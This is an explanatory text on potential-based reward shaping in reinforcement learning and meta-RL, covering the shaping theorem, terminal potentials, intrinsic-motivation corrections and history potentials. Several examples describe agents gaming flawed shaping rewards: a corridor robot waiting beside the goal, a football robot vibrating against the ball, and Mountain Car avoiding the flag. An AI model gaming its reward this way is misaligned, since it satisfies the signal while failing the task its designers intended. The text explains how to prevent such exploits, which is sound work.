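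The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, which gives each state a number. A useful potential estimates how promising the state is, but the theorem allows any function of the state. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's discount factor. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R.

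### Why the shaping rewards cancel

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a single run. A reward at step t counts for γᵗ of its value, so the first three contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

The terms for s₁ cancel, and so do the terms for s₂. After N steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run does end, the designer sets the potential to zero at that point, which also removes the term. In both cases,

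return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀)

The agent is in s₀ before it makes any choice, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and preserves the full ranking of policies. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, that shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies. For example, a policy that falls 0.3 short of the best return with shaping also falls 0.3 short without it.

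### The corridor with a potential

In the corridor from before, suppose the reward for entering the goal is 10 and the discount factor is 0.95. Φ is 1/d during the episode and 0 once it ends. A robot that waits forever at d = 1 now receives 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05 at each step, for a discounted total of −1. A robot that enters the goal from there receives 10 + 0.95 × 0 − 1 = 9.

| At d = 1 | No shaping | Raw 1/d reward | Potential Φ = 1/d |
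|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | 20 | −1 |
| Enter the goal | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Advantage of entering | 10 | −10 | 10 |

Pacing back and forth does not help either. A step from d = 1 to d = 2 earns −0.525 and the step back earns 0.45. Repeating the pair forever is worth −1, the same as standing still. Single steps in a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, but the whole loop gives no advantage.

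*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes *direct* shaping, which rewards the robot for its current potential, from potential-based shaping, which rewards an improvement in potential. Potential-based shaping removes the need to tune the goal reward to the smallest distance at which the robot can wait. The earlier bonus of 30 was too small when the robot could wait at a distance of 0.5. With potential-based shaping, waiting there is worth −2 and finishing is worth 28, so finishing is still better by 30.

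*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) points out that the discount factor in F has to be the one in the agent's own learning rule. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), mention that practitioners sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This often does no visible harm. But if entering the goal earns only 0.5, leaving out the discount factor makes the robot wait at d = 1, because waiting is worth 0 and entering is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With the discount factor, waiting is worth −1 and entering is still worth −0.5, so the robot enters.

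### Why no other form is safe in every task

Conversely, if F does not have the potential form, then for some combination of transitions and true reward, no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. The course notes *4 Inverse RL* give this version of the result.

To build such a task, suppose two levers both move the robot from s to s′, and F gives 1 more for the left lever. No potential could produce this difference, because both levers move the robot between the same two states. If the true reward is 0.5 higher for the right lever, shaping makes the left lever better by 0.5. The same construction works for two routes between the same states if they collect different discounted totals of shaping reward.

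Parr's example is a football robot that gets an extra reward for touching the ball. It can collect that reward repeatedly by vibrating against the ball, without ever trying to score. If the extra reward instead comes from changes in a potential that is higher when the robot has the ball, then each time it loses the ball it also loses the reward it gained by winning it, apart from discounting, so it has no reason to vibrate.

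The converse does not mean that every other shaping reward is harmful. The raw 1/d reward is safe in the corridor if the goal is worth more than 20. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) interprets the result as describing what is safe under all transition dynamics, and notes that designers have other options if they know more about the task or restrict the shaping reward further. For example, multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also harmless. But someone who intends to transfer a policy usually does not know all the tasks it will be used on, so a guarantee for every task is much more valuable than one for the training tasks.

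The guarantee covers only rewards that the designer adds to the true reward. It would not have helped with OpenAI's boat, because the boat's training signal did not include the true reward.

### The potential where an episode ends

The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed what it can do with two exits next to the same state. Exit g₁ gives a true reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. Exit g₂ gives 100 and has a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of 0, so the shaped rewards are

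g₁: 1,000γ  g₂: 100 + 10γ

The agent should choose g₂, but g₁ gives a higher return whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.95, g₁ gives 950 and g₂ gives 109.5.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step. He later found that this only moves the problem back by one state, since the sum then ends with the potential of the state before the exit, and those potentials can differ too. The solution is to keep the final shaping reward but set Φ(s_N) to zero when calculating it. This is why the robot in the corridor loses 1 on entering the goal, before it receives its 10. The deduction cancels the potential that the robot gained on the way.

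A time limit also counts as the end of an episode. If an episode stops after 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, a robot waiting at d = 1 keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, unless the designer sets the potential to zero on the last step. The same state can keep its usual potential when the episode continues past it. Designers who learn the potential from data have to impose this condition themselves, because the learning process doesn't guarantee it.

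### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, perhaps because the agent now has better estimates of which states are valuable. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to this case. If Φ_k is the version in force at step k, the shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ_(k+1)(s′) − Φ_k(s)

The shaping calculation must use the same potential for s′ when the agent arrives there and when it leaves, so that the sum cancels as before. The potentials must also stay within fixed bounds if the task never ends, or have a fixed value, usually zero, at the end of each episode.

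If the potential credited on one step differs from the potential deducted on the next, the agent keeps the difference. Suppose the robot waits at d = 1 and receives credit for a potential of 1. The designer then lowers the potential there to 0.5, so the robot's next step deducts only 0.5. The robot gains 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 by waiting where the potential was about to fall.

This mistake can occur in modern systems because many store transitions and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored shaping rewards. Recomputing only the arrival term with a newer potential breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both terms with the current potential restores the fixed form until the potential changes again, but each revision gives the learner a different shaped problem, and the theorem does not cover how well the learner will adapt.

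The guarantee also depends on what determines the potential. If Φ changes only with time, the guarantee holds once time is added to the state. If Φ depends on a belief about the task, the state must include that belief too, and Lidayan and colleagues (covered in the next section) use the agent's whole history. If Φ depends on the learner's own weights or stored data, the result applies to a much larger process that includes the learner. Bahrpeyma warns that preserving the best behaviour in that process does not guarantee preserving it in the original task.

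### Bonuses that are not potentials

Many useful bonuses, such as those for novelty, have no obvious potential function. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes et al., 2024) introduces PBIM, a method that converts such bonuses into a form that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In its simplest version, the agent keeps each bonus until the final step of the episode, when it loses their total, adjusted for discounting.

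The adjustment can be large. At a discount factor of 0.95, cancelling a bonus of 1 received ten steps earlier requires a final deduction of 1/0.95¹⁰, or about 1.7. If the bonus came 100 steps earlier, the deduction is about 169. The discounted total is still correct, but a learning algorithm may have difficulty attributing so large a penalty to a bonus received so long before.

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a later method from the same group, can spread the deductions over the episode. For a bonus of 1, it could deduct 1/0.95, or about 1.05, on the next step. It must recover every bonus in full by the end of the episode and cannot deduct a bonus before the agent receives it.

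Both methods assume that a bonus does not depend on actions the agent takes afterwards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents ADOPS, a method that drops this assumption. ADOPS uses the agent's estimates of true reward and bonus reward to adjust the bonus at each step, so that actions with lower true value remain worse after shaping and the best actions remain equally good. Bahrpeyma reports that ADOPS kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, where earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. Its guarantee applies once training has settled on stable policies, so it offers less protection while the estimates are still poor.

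Bahrpeyma's review lists the assumptions behind each form:

| Form | Shaping reward | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed potential | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Φ does not change, and is zero wherever an episode ends |
| Changing potential | γΦ_(k+1)(s′) − Φ_k(s) | Both versions are available when the step happens, and the potential at the end is fixed |
| PBIM | Any suitable bonus, with a deduction on the last step | Episodes end after a fixed number of steps, and no bonus depends on later actions |
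| GRM | Any suitable bonus, with scheduled deductions | Episodes end, and the schedule recovers every bonus in full |
| ADOPS | A bonus with a correction from value estimates | Training settles on stable policies, and the correction keeps the best actions best |

The simplest alternative is to fade out the shaping reward, as HyperX does. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes another such method, PIES, which works for any bonus because the agent trains on the true reward alone at the end. The agent then has no guidance from the bonus, so the designer has to decide how long to keep the bonus.

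### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping cannot change the best policy, yet it can change how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, explains how both can be true. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate by a fraction α of the error

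r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

One learner receives the shaping reward and starts with all its estimates at zero. Another receives no shaping reward but starts with every estimate in state s equal to Φ(s). If both step from d = 3 to d = 2 in the corridor, the first learner's error is its shaping reward, 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.14. The second learner's error is the discounted estimate at d = 2 minus the estimate at d = 3, which is also 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.33.

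Wiewiora proves by induction that the errors stay equal as long as the two learners have the same experiences. The learners' estimates in a state always differ by Φ(s) for every action. A learner that chooses by comparing estimates therefore behaves the same way in both cases. This includes a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate, and one that usually does but occasionally moves at random.

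The potential thus acts as a set of initial estimates, which experience gradually corrects. Matignon and colleagues likewise used distance to set their mouse's initial estimates instead of including it in the reward. Wiewiora recommends this simpler approach for tasks with a limited number of separate states. Shaping may still be useful when states are continuous and the designer cannot easily set the initial estimates.

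*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

### What makes a good potential

If the potential Φ(s) equals V*(s), the best achievable return from each state, learning becomes very easy because the agent can identify the best action from the immediate shaped reward, without looking ahead. In the corridor, V* is 10 at d = 1, 9.5 at d = 2 and so on, so every step towards the goal earns a shaped reward of 0, while waiting at d = 1 earns −0.5.

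Designers rarely know V*, but they can often estimate it. In one of the 1999 experiments that Klassen describes, an agent crossed a grid at a cost of 1 per step, and its moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time, with a random direction otherwise. The researchers used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. In another, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential there was

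Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The agent gains this once for each flag, and has no reason to linger once it has the flag.

A poor potential can make learning slower than no shaping at all. For example, if Φ = 1/d in a corridor where the robot can wait at d = 0.05, then Φ at that point is 20. Entering the goal from there gives an immediate reward of 10 − 20 = −10, while waiting gives −1 per step. Entering is still best, because waiting forever adds up to −20. But a learner that has not yet discovered how the penalties for waiting add up receives a much larger immediate penalty for entering, and may avoid the goal for a long time.

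Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a perfect potential, Φ = V*, on a 25 × 25 grid and found that how well it worked depended on the learner's starting estimates. If these are zero, the best action's estimate stays at zero after the agent tries it, the same as the estimate for every untried action. The agent must then try the bad actions to find out that they are worse. If the estimates start slightly below zero, the best action's estimate rises above those of the untried actions the first time the agent tries it.

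Wiewiora's result implies that adding a constant to the potential has a similar effect to changing the starting estimates. In theory the constant is irrelevant because it changes every return by the same amount, but Bahrpeyma notes that such a shift measurably improved shaping in experiments with neural networks. Wiewiora also cites work showing that the time a learner needs to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its estimates start too low. The growth is only polynomial if the estimates start too high and the environment is deterministic, because untried actions look attractive and the learner keeps testing them.

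### An old potential and a new goal

Suppose a shaping reward uses the distance to a goal ten cells to the robot's right. A new task puts the goal ten cells to the robot's left, but the designer forgets to update the shaping reward. Entering the new goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while entering the old one does neither.

With the raw 1/d reward, walking left to the new goal gives a return of about 6.8, including the small rewards along the way, while walking right and waiting one cell from the old goal gives about 14.7. The best policy is therefore to ignore the new goal, and more training will only make the robot better at ignoring it.

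With Φ = 1/d, the return is 6.2 for walking left and −0.1 for waiting by the old goal. Without shaping, the returns are 6.3 and 0. Shaping subtracts the starting potential of 0.1 from both, so the best policy for the new task is unchanged, even though the designer built the potential for a different task.

The robot may still take a long time to find that policy. Its first step to the right earns a shaping reward of about 0.006, while a first step to the left earns about −0.014. In Wiewiora's terms, the robot starts with high value estimates for cells near the old goal, and it has to visit those cells to lower them. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first wait beside the old goal lowers its estimate for waiting there only from 1 to 0.995. If the robot stops exploring before the estimates have fallen far enough, it may never reach the left-hand end.

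For a learner with limited experience, the two kinds of shaping can produce the same failure for a while, but further exploration can correct it only if an old potential caused it. This matters most when the true reward is sparse. In Xiong and colleagues' sparse navigation test, an old potential would have given MAML feedback at every step but encouraged the same fruitless search towards the training goals.

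Transfer can also expose a mistake in the potential at the end of the episode that was harmless in training. Suppose training had a single exit worth 100, and the designer gave it a potential of 1,000 instead of zero. The error only made leaving more attractive, so the robot still learned to go to the exit. In the new task, that exit is worth nothing and a second one, with a potential of 10, is worth 100. The robot now faces Grześ's two exits, and with the old potential, the best policy under the written reward is to leave by the exit that is worth nothing.

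## What changes when the thing being shaped is a learning algorithm?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a bad shaping reward spoils one policy for one task. In meta-RL, the outer loop uses the reward to train the weights that control how the policy explores each new task. If the shaping reward favours ending exploration too early, the policy will stop exploring too early in every later task, and designs such as RL² do not update those weights at test time.

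Lidayan and colleagues treat shaping a learning algorithm as ordinary reward shaping in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), where the learning algorithm is the policy and the state includes the full history. A shaping reward can then depend on anything in the history, including how much the agent has learned. They note that few researchers had used shaping rewards to guide a meta-learner, and that nobody had investigated whether such rewards change which learning algorithm is best.

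### Information and opportunity

Let V\*(s, h) be the highest expected return available from position s after history h, and let h₀ be the history at the start. Lidayan and colleagues split this value into two parts:

value of opportunity = V\*(s, h₀)

value of information = V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)

Opportunity is the value the position would have for an agent that had learned nothing yet, and information is the change in that value due to what the agent has learned.

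The caterpillar hatched on a weed and can check a bush, which has food worth 150 per step in 10% of cases. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 420 and checking the bush first is worth 600. When the caterpillar reaches the bush, before the first bite, its position is worth 637, all of which is opportunity. If there is food, staying is worth 3,000, so the information is worth 2,363. If there is none, the best plan is to go back, which is worth 394, so the information is worth −243. This definition counts bad news as a loss, but the information is worth about 18 on average.

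Many common algorithms miss this gain because they compare fixed policies and ignore the option to switch later. Going to the bush and staying there is worth 280 on average, less than the 420 for staying at the weed, so such an algorithm would never check the bush. A bonus for new observations can make up for this. Other shaping rewards correct a wrong estimate of opportunity. For example, a reward for being near the goal helps an algorithm whose initial estimates don't reflect the goal's value.

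The split also explains some failures of shaping. The pictures on the randomly changing television mentioned earlier have no information value because they don't help the agent earn anything. A penalty for surprise can keep a driverless taxi away from erratic drivers, and the opportunity near them really is lower. But Lidayan and colleagues point out that the same penalty could also send the taxi on a detour around Times Square, because the adverts there are hard to predict.

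### Potentials over the whole history

The shaping reward they propose has the same form as before, with the history in place of the state:

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

Here φ can be any number calculated from the history, such as how many different rooms the agent has visited. A potential that depends only on the current state cannot express this count, because the agent can be in the same state after visiting two rooms or twenty.

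According to their Theorem 4.2, the best learning algorithm under the shaped reward is guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal for the true reward if and only if the shaping reward has this form. One direction of the proof applies the cancellation from the 1999 theorem to histories. Only the potential of h₀ remains, and every learning algorithm starts from the same h₀, so shaping lowers all their expected returns by the same amount.

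The other direction resembles the earlier two-lever example. For a bonus that differs from the potential form by Δ on one transition, Lidayan and colleagues construct a task in which one action earns Δ/2 more true reward but the bonus favours the other by Δ.

### Only the meta-learner receives the shaping reward

The theorem assumes that the shaping reward, F, never enters the history. Of the three roles of reward described earlier, shaping changes the training signal but not the input. The inner loop receives the true reward at each step, and only the outer loop adds F when it scores the result. Lidayan and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that F is fully known from the start, so it should not count as evidence about the task.

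An RL² network takes the last reward as an input. For the theorem's assumption to hold in a bandit, that input has to remain the actual payout, 0 or 1, while the algorithm that trains the weights uses the payout plus F. Adding the bonus inside the simulated environment would normally change both numbers, and the theorem would no longer describe the setup. The next section covers policies that receive the shaping reward as an input.

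### A bandit whose bad arm pays first

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on the two-armed bandit from an earlier example, with payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and ten pulls. The agent was a recurrent network that received the last arm pulled, its payout and the number of pulls left. The outer loop was A2C, a standard algorithm.

Without shaping, early versions of the agent tried both arms too often, and A2C only gradually trained them to settle on one. The researchers therefore chose a potential that favours settling, equal to the number of times the agent has pulled the first arm that paid out. They compared three conditions, with 10 training runs each:

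| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No shaping | Gradually learned to stop trying both arms |
| Pull count as a potential | Settled on one arm and reached low regret sooner, and still converged to the best strategy |
| Pull count as a raw bonus | Stuck with one arm too often and never reached the best regret |

Regret here is the sum over the ten pulls of 0.9 minus the chosen arm's probability of giving a reward. Always pulling the good arm gives 0, and choosing at random gives 4.

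The raw bonus fails because it can favor sticking with a bad arm. Suppose the agent pulls the bad arm first and happens to get a reward. Starting with that pull, it receives a bonus at every step equal to its pull count for that arm. If it sticks with the arm, the ten bonuses rise from 1 to 10 and add up to 55, and the nine remaining pulls add 0.9 in true reward on average, for a total of 55.9. If it switches at once, the count stays at 1, so the bonuses add up to 10 and the remaining pulls add 8.1 on average, for a total of 18.1. These totals leave out the reward from the first pull, which is the same either way, and ignore discounting.

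The researchers used these bonus sizes without rescaling them, although A2C had a discount factor of 0.8. Even with that discount, sticking earns more, about 17.3 compared with 7.6. No run of losses would make switching worthwhile, because each pull of the first winning arm raises the bonus by at least 1, while changing arms can improve a pull's expected payout by at most 0.8.

The first arm to give a reward is usually the good one, so the potential is a useful hint. If the agent plays well until its first win, that win comes from the bad arm in only about 6% of tasks. A perfect strategy has an average regret of about 0.62, and one that always sticks with the first winner has about 0.90. The raw bonus therefore adds a modest amount of regret on average, but almost all of it falls on the tasks where the first win came from the bad arm, because the agent then keeps pulling an arm that gives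 a reward once in ten pulls.

With the potential, pulling the first winner earns 0.8 more shaping reward than pulling the other arm, whatever the count, until the last pull. This gives the meta-learner early feedback that favours settling. The shaping reward cancels this extra by the end, so the agent cannot gain overall by sticking with a bad arm.

### What happens on the last pull

The repayment depends on what happens to the potential after the agent's ten pulls. In the same unlucky case, without discounting, the potential is 1 after the first pull. If the agent sticks, the potential rises to 10, so the remaining nine pulls earn 9 in shaping reward and 0.9 in true reward, a total of 9.9. If it switches, the potential stays at 1 and those pulls earn 8.1 in true reward. If the agent could keep its final potential, it would still score higher by sticking, even though the bonus has the required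 form.

Setting the final potential to zero removes this advantage. Both strategies then lose the potential of 1 they had after the first pull, so sticking scores −0.1 and switching scores 7.1. The difference is 7.2, the same as without shaping.

At the discount factor of 0.8 used in the experiment, a leftover potential would do less harm. After the first pull, the potential would be worth about 1.2 more to an agent that sticks, but switching would earn about 3.5 more in true reward. By the last pull the balance has changed, because sticking adds 0.8 through the potential and switching can add as much only if the agent is certain that the other arm is better.

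Lidayan and colleagues explain in an appendix that they followed Grześ in setting the potential to zero at the tenth step, so the experiment satisfies the terminal condition. The theorem as stated doesn't include this condition, and Bahrpeyma doesn't list it separately for the meta-RL result either.

This omission matters more for histories than for states. A state potential can produce only some bonuses, because different routes can lead to the same state. Each history can be reached by only one route, so a designer can construct a history potential for any bonus by working forward one step at a time. Without discounting, this potential is the running total of the bonus. For example, if the bonus is the raw pull count, the potential goes 1, 3, 6 and so on up to 55. Since the formula alone doesn't rule out any bonus, the safety of a history potential depends on the end condition, which requires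 the potential to be zero when a finite trial is over, or to stay within fixed bounds if learning never ends.

The "only if" half of the theorem also needs a small qualification when potentials are bounded. A bonus equal to the last true reward doubles every reward, so it leaves the best algorithm unchanged. But in general no bounded potential can produce this bonus, because total reward differs between futures.

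Lidayan and colleagues bound the loss that a leftover potential can cause. Over k steps, the best algorithm under the shaped reward loses at most 2γᵏφ_max, where φ_max is the potential's largest possible size. For the bandit this is about 2.1, roughly half of the best possible discounted return, so the bound still allows a large loss when trials are short.

Because an RL² agent carries its memory from one episode of a task to the next, the potential should drop to zero only when the task changes. PBIM, described earlier, cancels all bonuses at the end of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues consider this inappropriate for bonuses that reward gaining information, because the agent can still use that information in the next episode.

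### Mountain Car

A potential over the history can also help in ordinary reinforcement learning. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car starts at the bottom of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up to the flag, so it must first go up the opposite slope to build up speed. The reward is −1 per step, and an episode lasts 200 steps unless the car reaches the flag sooner.

Lidayan and colleagues trained the car with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They compared three ways of using the car's displacement, which is its horizontal distance from the lowest point, with 10 training runs for each.

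Adding a reward of 4 times the car's raw displacement at every step took it further up the slopes early in training, but it later learned to avoid the flag. As in the corridor, a car that averages more than 0.25 from the bottom gains by prolonging the episode, because the added reward exceeds the 1 it loses per step. A smaller multiplier might have prevented this.

When they used displacement as a potential over states, the car had no reason to avoid the flag, but it learned no faster than without shaping. They suggest this was because the car was penalised each time it rolled back down, which it has to do to build up speed.

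Their third version used the maximum displacement so far as a potential over the history. Rolling back does not reduce a maximum, so the car kept the credit for getting higher than before. To stop one lucky run from counting in full, they moved the recorded maximum only halfway towards each new high. If the recorded maximum is 0.2 and the car reaches 0.4, the recorded maximum becomes 0.3. This value carries over from one episode to the next. With this potential, the car explored further and reached the flag sooner than without shaping, and it did not learn to avoid the flag.

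### Potentials that can only rise

Theorem 4.2 does not cover the Mountain Car result, because it concerns the best learning algorithm over a whole lifetime, whereas PPO searches for a policy that does well in a single episode. Within one episode, the potential at the end can depend on the policy, so a policy could be rewarded for setting records that don't improve the true return.

Theorem 4.3 covers this case, provided the potential is bounded and never falls during training. For any tolerance ε > 0, there is a point in training after which every policy that is best under the shaped reward has a true return within ε of the best possible.

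The proof again adds up the shaping rewards over an episode. For an episode of N steps starting at training step t, this leaves

γᴺφ(h_(t+N)) − φ(h_t)

Only the final potential depends on the policy. Because the potential never falls and has an upper limit, it can rise by more than ε only a limited number of times. After the last such rise, no policy can gain more than ε by raising it further.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with 100 levers, of which one gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers tried. Once the agent has tried all of them, the potential stays at 100, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the shaping reward is −10 at every step, whichever lever it pulls. In 32 runs, agents with this potential tried more levers on average than agents without shaping and still converged on the right one. Agents that instead received a bonus for varied behaviour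 kept alternating between the right lever and useless ones.

Prediction error does not meet the conditions because it can go up and down. The researchers therefore rebuilt a curiosity bonus from two parts. A fixed measure of how unfamiliar each state is serves as an ordinary state potential, and the best accuracy the agent's model of its environment has reached so far serves as a history potential. They tested this in a row of eight states with a random television near the start and the only reward at the far end. When the original bonus was large enough, the agent reliably ended up watching the television. With the rebuilt bonus, it found the reward sooner than with no bonus and kept collecting it.

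The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. If lengths vary, a constant potential can favour short episodes. With a potential of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, the leftover term is worth about 3.7 after 100 steps and 1.3 after 200. Adding the shaping rewards from the missing steps when an episode ends early fixes this, and the researchers did so in Mountain Car.

Theorem 4.3 gives no way to calculate when training reaches the safe point. A car may go thousands of episodes without a new record and then set one, so a flat potential does not rule out another large rise.

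### Estimating the value of information

History potentials can include a measure of what the agent has learned, but somebody has to calculate that measure. A common choice is *information gain*, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about its environment. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how its environment works. This resembles Theorem 4.3 in that the distortion disappears as learning finishes, but here it disappears because the agent runs out of things to learn, and no potential is required.

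Information gain is difficult to compute in large environments because the agent has to track its beliefs about everything that could vary. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) ask whether the prediction errors of a trained sequence model could replace information gain. They use meta-RL to train exploration policies with no task reward, and derive the curiosity reward from a frozen model that predicts the next observation.

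They prove that no such reward, calculated from finitely many predictions, gives an unbiased estimate of information gain in every BAMDP. A reward for surprise, for example, counts the environment's randomness as well as the information gained. A television that shows one of two pictures at random produces one bit of surprise at every step but no information gain. A better reward measures how much the current observation improves predictions of later ones. It ignores independent random pictures but is still biased in other cases. If a ball drifts at random, knowing where it is now helps an agent predict where it will be next, even if the agent already knows exactly how the ball moves.

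Elmoznino and colleagues have a more positive result for problems, such as bandits, in which each outcome depends only on the action and the hidden facts, not on the current state. In these problems, the estimate based on later observations approaches the true information gain as trajectories get longer.

How much the bias matters depends on how the designer uses the estimate. If the estimate of information serves as a potential over histories, with the right terminal condition, a poor estimate can slow learning but cannot change which algorithm is best. Elmoznino and colleagues' exploration policies receive the estimate as their only reward, so any bias in it becomes part of what they learn to maximize.

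### Which tasks the guarantee covers

The evidence for history potentials in meta-RL comes from one bandit with two arms and ten pulls. Mountain Car and the levers are single tasks in which an ordinary algorithm learns an ordinary policy. Lidayan et al. published their work at ICLR 2025. Neither Caron et al. nor Elmoznino et al. test history potentials on a harder set of meta-RL tasks. Bahrpeyma writes that his 2026 review does not independently confirm either theorem for deep reinforcement learning as people implement it.

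Theorem 4.2 also describes the best algorithm, which the outer loop may never find. A2C found it in the bandit, where the solution needs only a running score. In a harder domain, training could settle on a poor exploration strategy even without shaping, and a misleading potential could make that more likely. The displacement potential in Mountain Car is a mild example, since it left the best policy unchanged but did not help PPO find it.

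Even a perfect outer loop produces an algorithm that is best only for the training distribution. In the earlier example with changed payouts, a policy trained on the original bandit usually stayed with the worse arm after a win. A history potential that works as intended leads to the same policy as training without shaping, and so to the same loss.

The cancellation happens along every individual history, so it doesn't depend on the training distribution. If designers resume meta-training on bandits with the new payouts, they can keep the old potential without changing which algorithm is best. However, the potential would still favour the first arm that pays, which is now often the wrong one, so the outer loop might need more training than it would without shaping.

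## What happens when a policy is meta-trained on dense rewards and tested on sparse ones?

The guarantee for history potentials assumes that the policy never receives the shaping reward as an input, but experiments with dense rewards do not always meet that condition. Researchers often use a dense reward, usually based on distance, to make meta-training easier, then switch to a sparse one at test. If the policy relied on the dense reward as an input to adapt, it no longer has that information after the switch.

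### Measuring instead of searching

Suppose an RL² robot has to find a hidden goal on a plane and receives a reward of 1/d at every step, where d is its distance from the goal. A reward of 0.2 means the goal is 5 units away. As with the earlier dense reward, three readings from points not on one line locate the goal exactly.

With the goal at (3, 4), two steps are enough:

| Robot's position | Reward | Distance squared |
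|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.200 | 25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.224 | 20 |
| (1, 1) | 0.277 | 13 |

If the goal is at (x, y), the step to the right lowers the squared distance by 2x − 1, and the step upwards lowers it by 2y − 1. The decreases were 5 and 7, so the goal is at (3, 4).

A policy that triangulates like this earns more than one that searches, so successful meta-training tends to produce it. In a square 10 units on each side, the robot needs two measuring steps and then a walk of at most about 14 units. If it could detect the goal only from within 0.5 units, it would have to sweep the square in lanes 1 unit apart, a route of about 100 units. Meta-training on 1/d provides no incentive to learn such a sweep or to remember where the robot has already looked.

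Now suppose the test reward is 1 within 0.5 of the goal and 0 everywhere else, so the robot's three readings are all 0. Under the training reward of 1/d, a reading of 0 would mean the goal was infinitely far away, and no training task produced one. Each 0 does show that the goal is not within 0.5 of where the robot took that reading, but only a policy that had learned to search could use this information. This robot's policy never learned to, so its next move depends on how its network happens to generalise.

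A dense test reward can also mislead the policy if its scale differs from the one used in training. With a reward of 1/(2d), a goal at distance 2 gives 0.25, the reward for distance 4 in training. In the example above, every squared distance would appear four times as large, so the same calculation would put the goal at (10.5, 14.5). Starting from (1, 1), the robot would pass within 0.1 of the real goal. Unless the episode ended there, it would continue towards a point about 13 units beyond the goal.

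A policy that moves in whichever direction raises the reward would still find the goal, because 1/(2d) is also highest there. But it would earn slightly less in training because it has to keep testing directions. Varying the scale during meta-training would be a better precaution. The robot could then learn to take a fourth reading from a position off the circle through the other three, which would give it enough information to work out both the scale and the goal.

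### Where the dense reward enters

Designers can avoid the change of input by giving the dense reward only to the outer loop. The policy then receives the sparse reward in both training and testing, so it has to learn to search, while the outer loop uses distances to measure the policy's performance.

A flaw in the dense reward can still affect what the policy learns. Suppose each trial has two episodes in the corridor where waiting next to the goal was worth 20 and entering it was worth 10. The robot receives only the sparse reward, so it has to enter the goal once to learn the goal's location. In the second episode it knows the location, and the outer loop gives it a higher score for stopping one step short. Meta-training therefore favours a robot that finds each new goal and then waits beside it, and the robot would do the same at test even though it never received a distance.

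When the policy does receive the dense reward, the designer has both problems. In methods such as MAML, switching to sparse rewards changes the gradient update rather than an input.

### MAESN

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* (Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues, 2018) introduced a gradient method called MAESN. Its policy receives the state and a list of random numbers, z, which is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. This lets a robot follow one plan throughout the episode, whereas a robot that randomises each action separately tends to jitter around its starting point.

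The inner loop adjusts the mean and spread of the distribution over z to raise the return. The outer loop trains the policy so that its return is high after one such update. It also keeps each training task's starting distribution close to a standard normal, so that a new task can start from the standard normal.

The equations for both loops contain the same reward. It was dense in meta-training, and at test the inner loop had to work from a sparse one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and describe the dense reward as mild instrumentation of meta-training. They used three families of tasks, each with 100 training tasks:

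- **Block pushing:** a robot hand has to push one of several blocks to a target, without being told which block counts.
- **Wheeled robot:** the robot has to drive to a hidden goal.
- **Ant:** the four-legged robot has to walk to a hidden goal.

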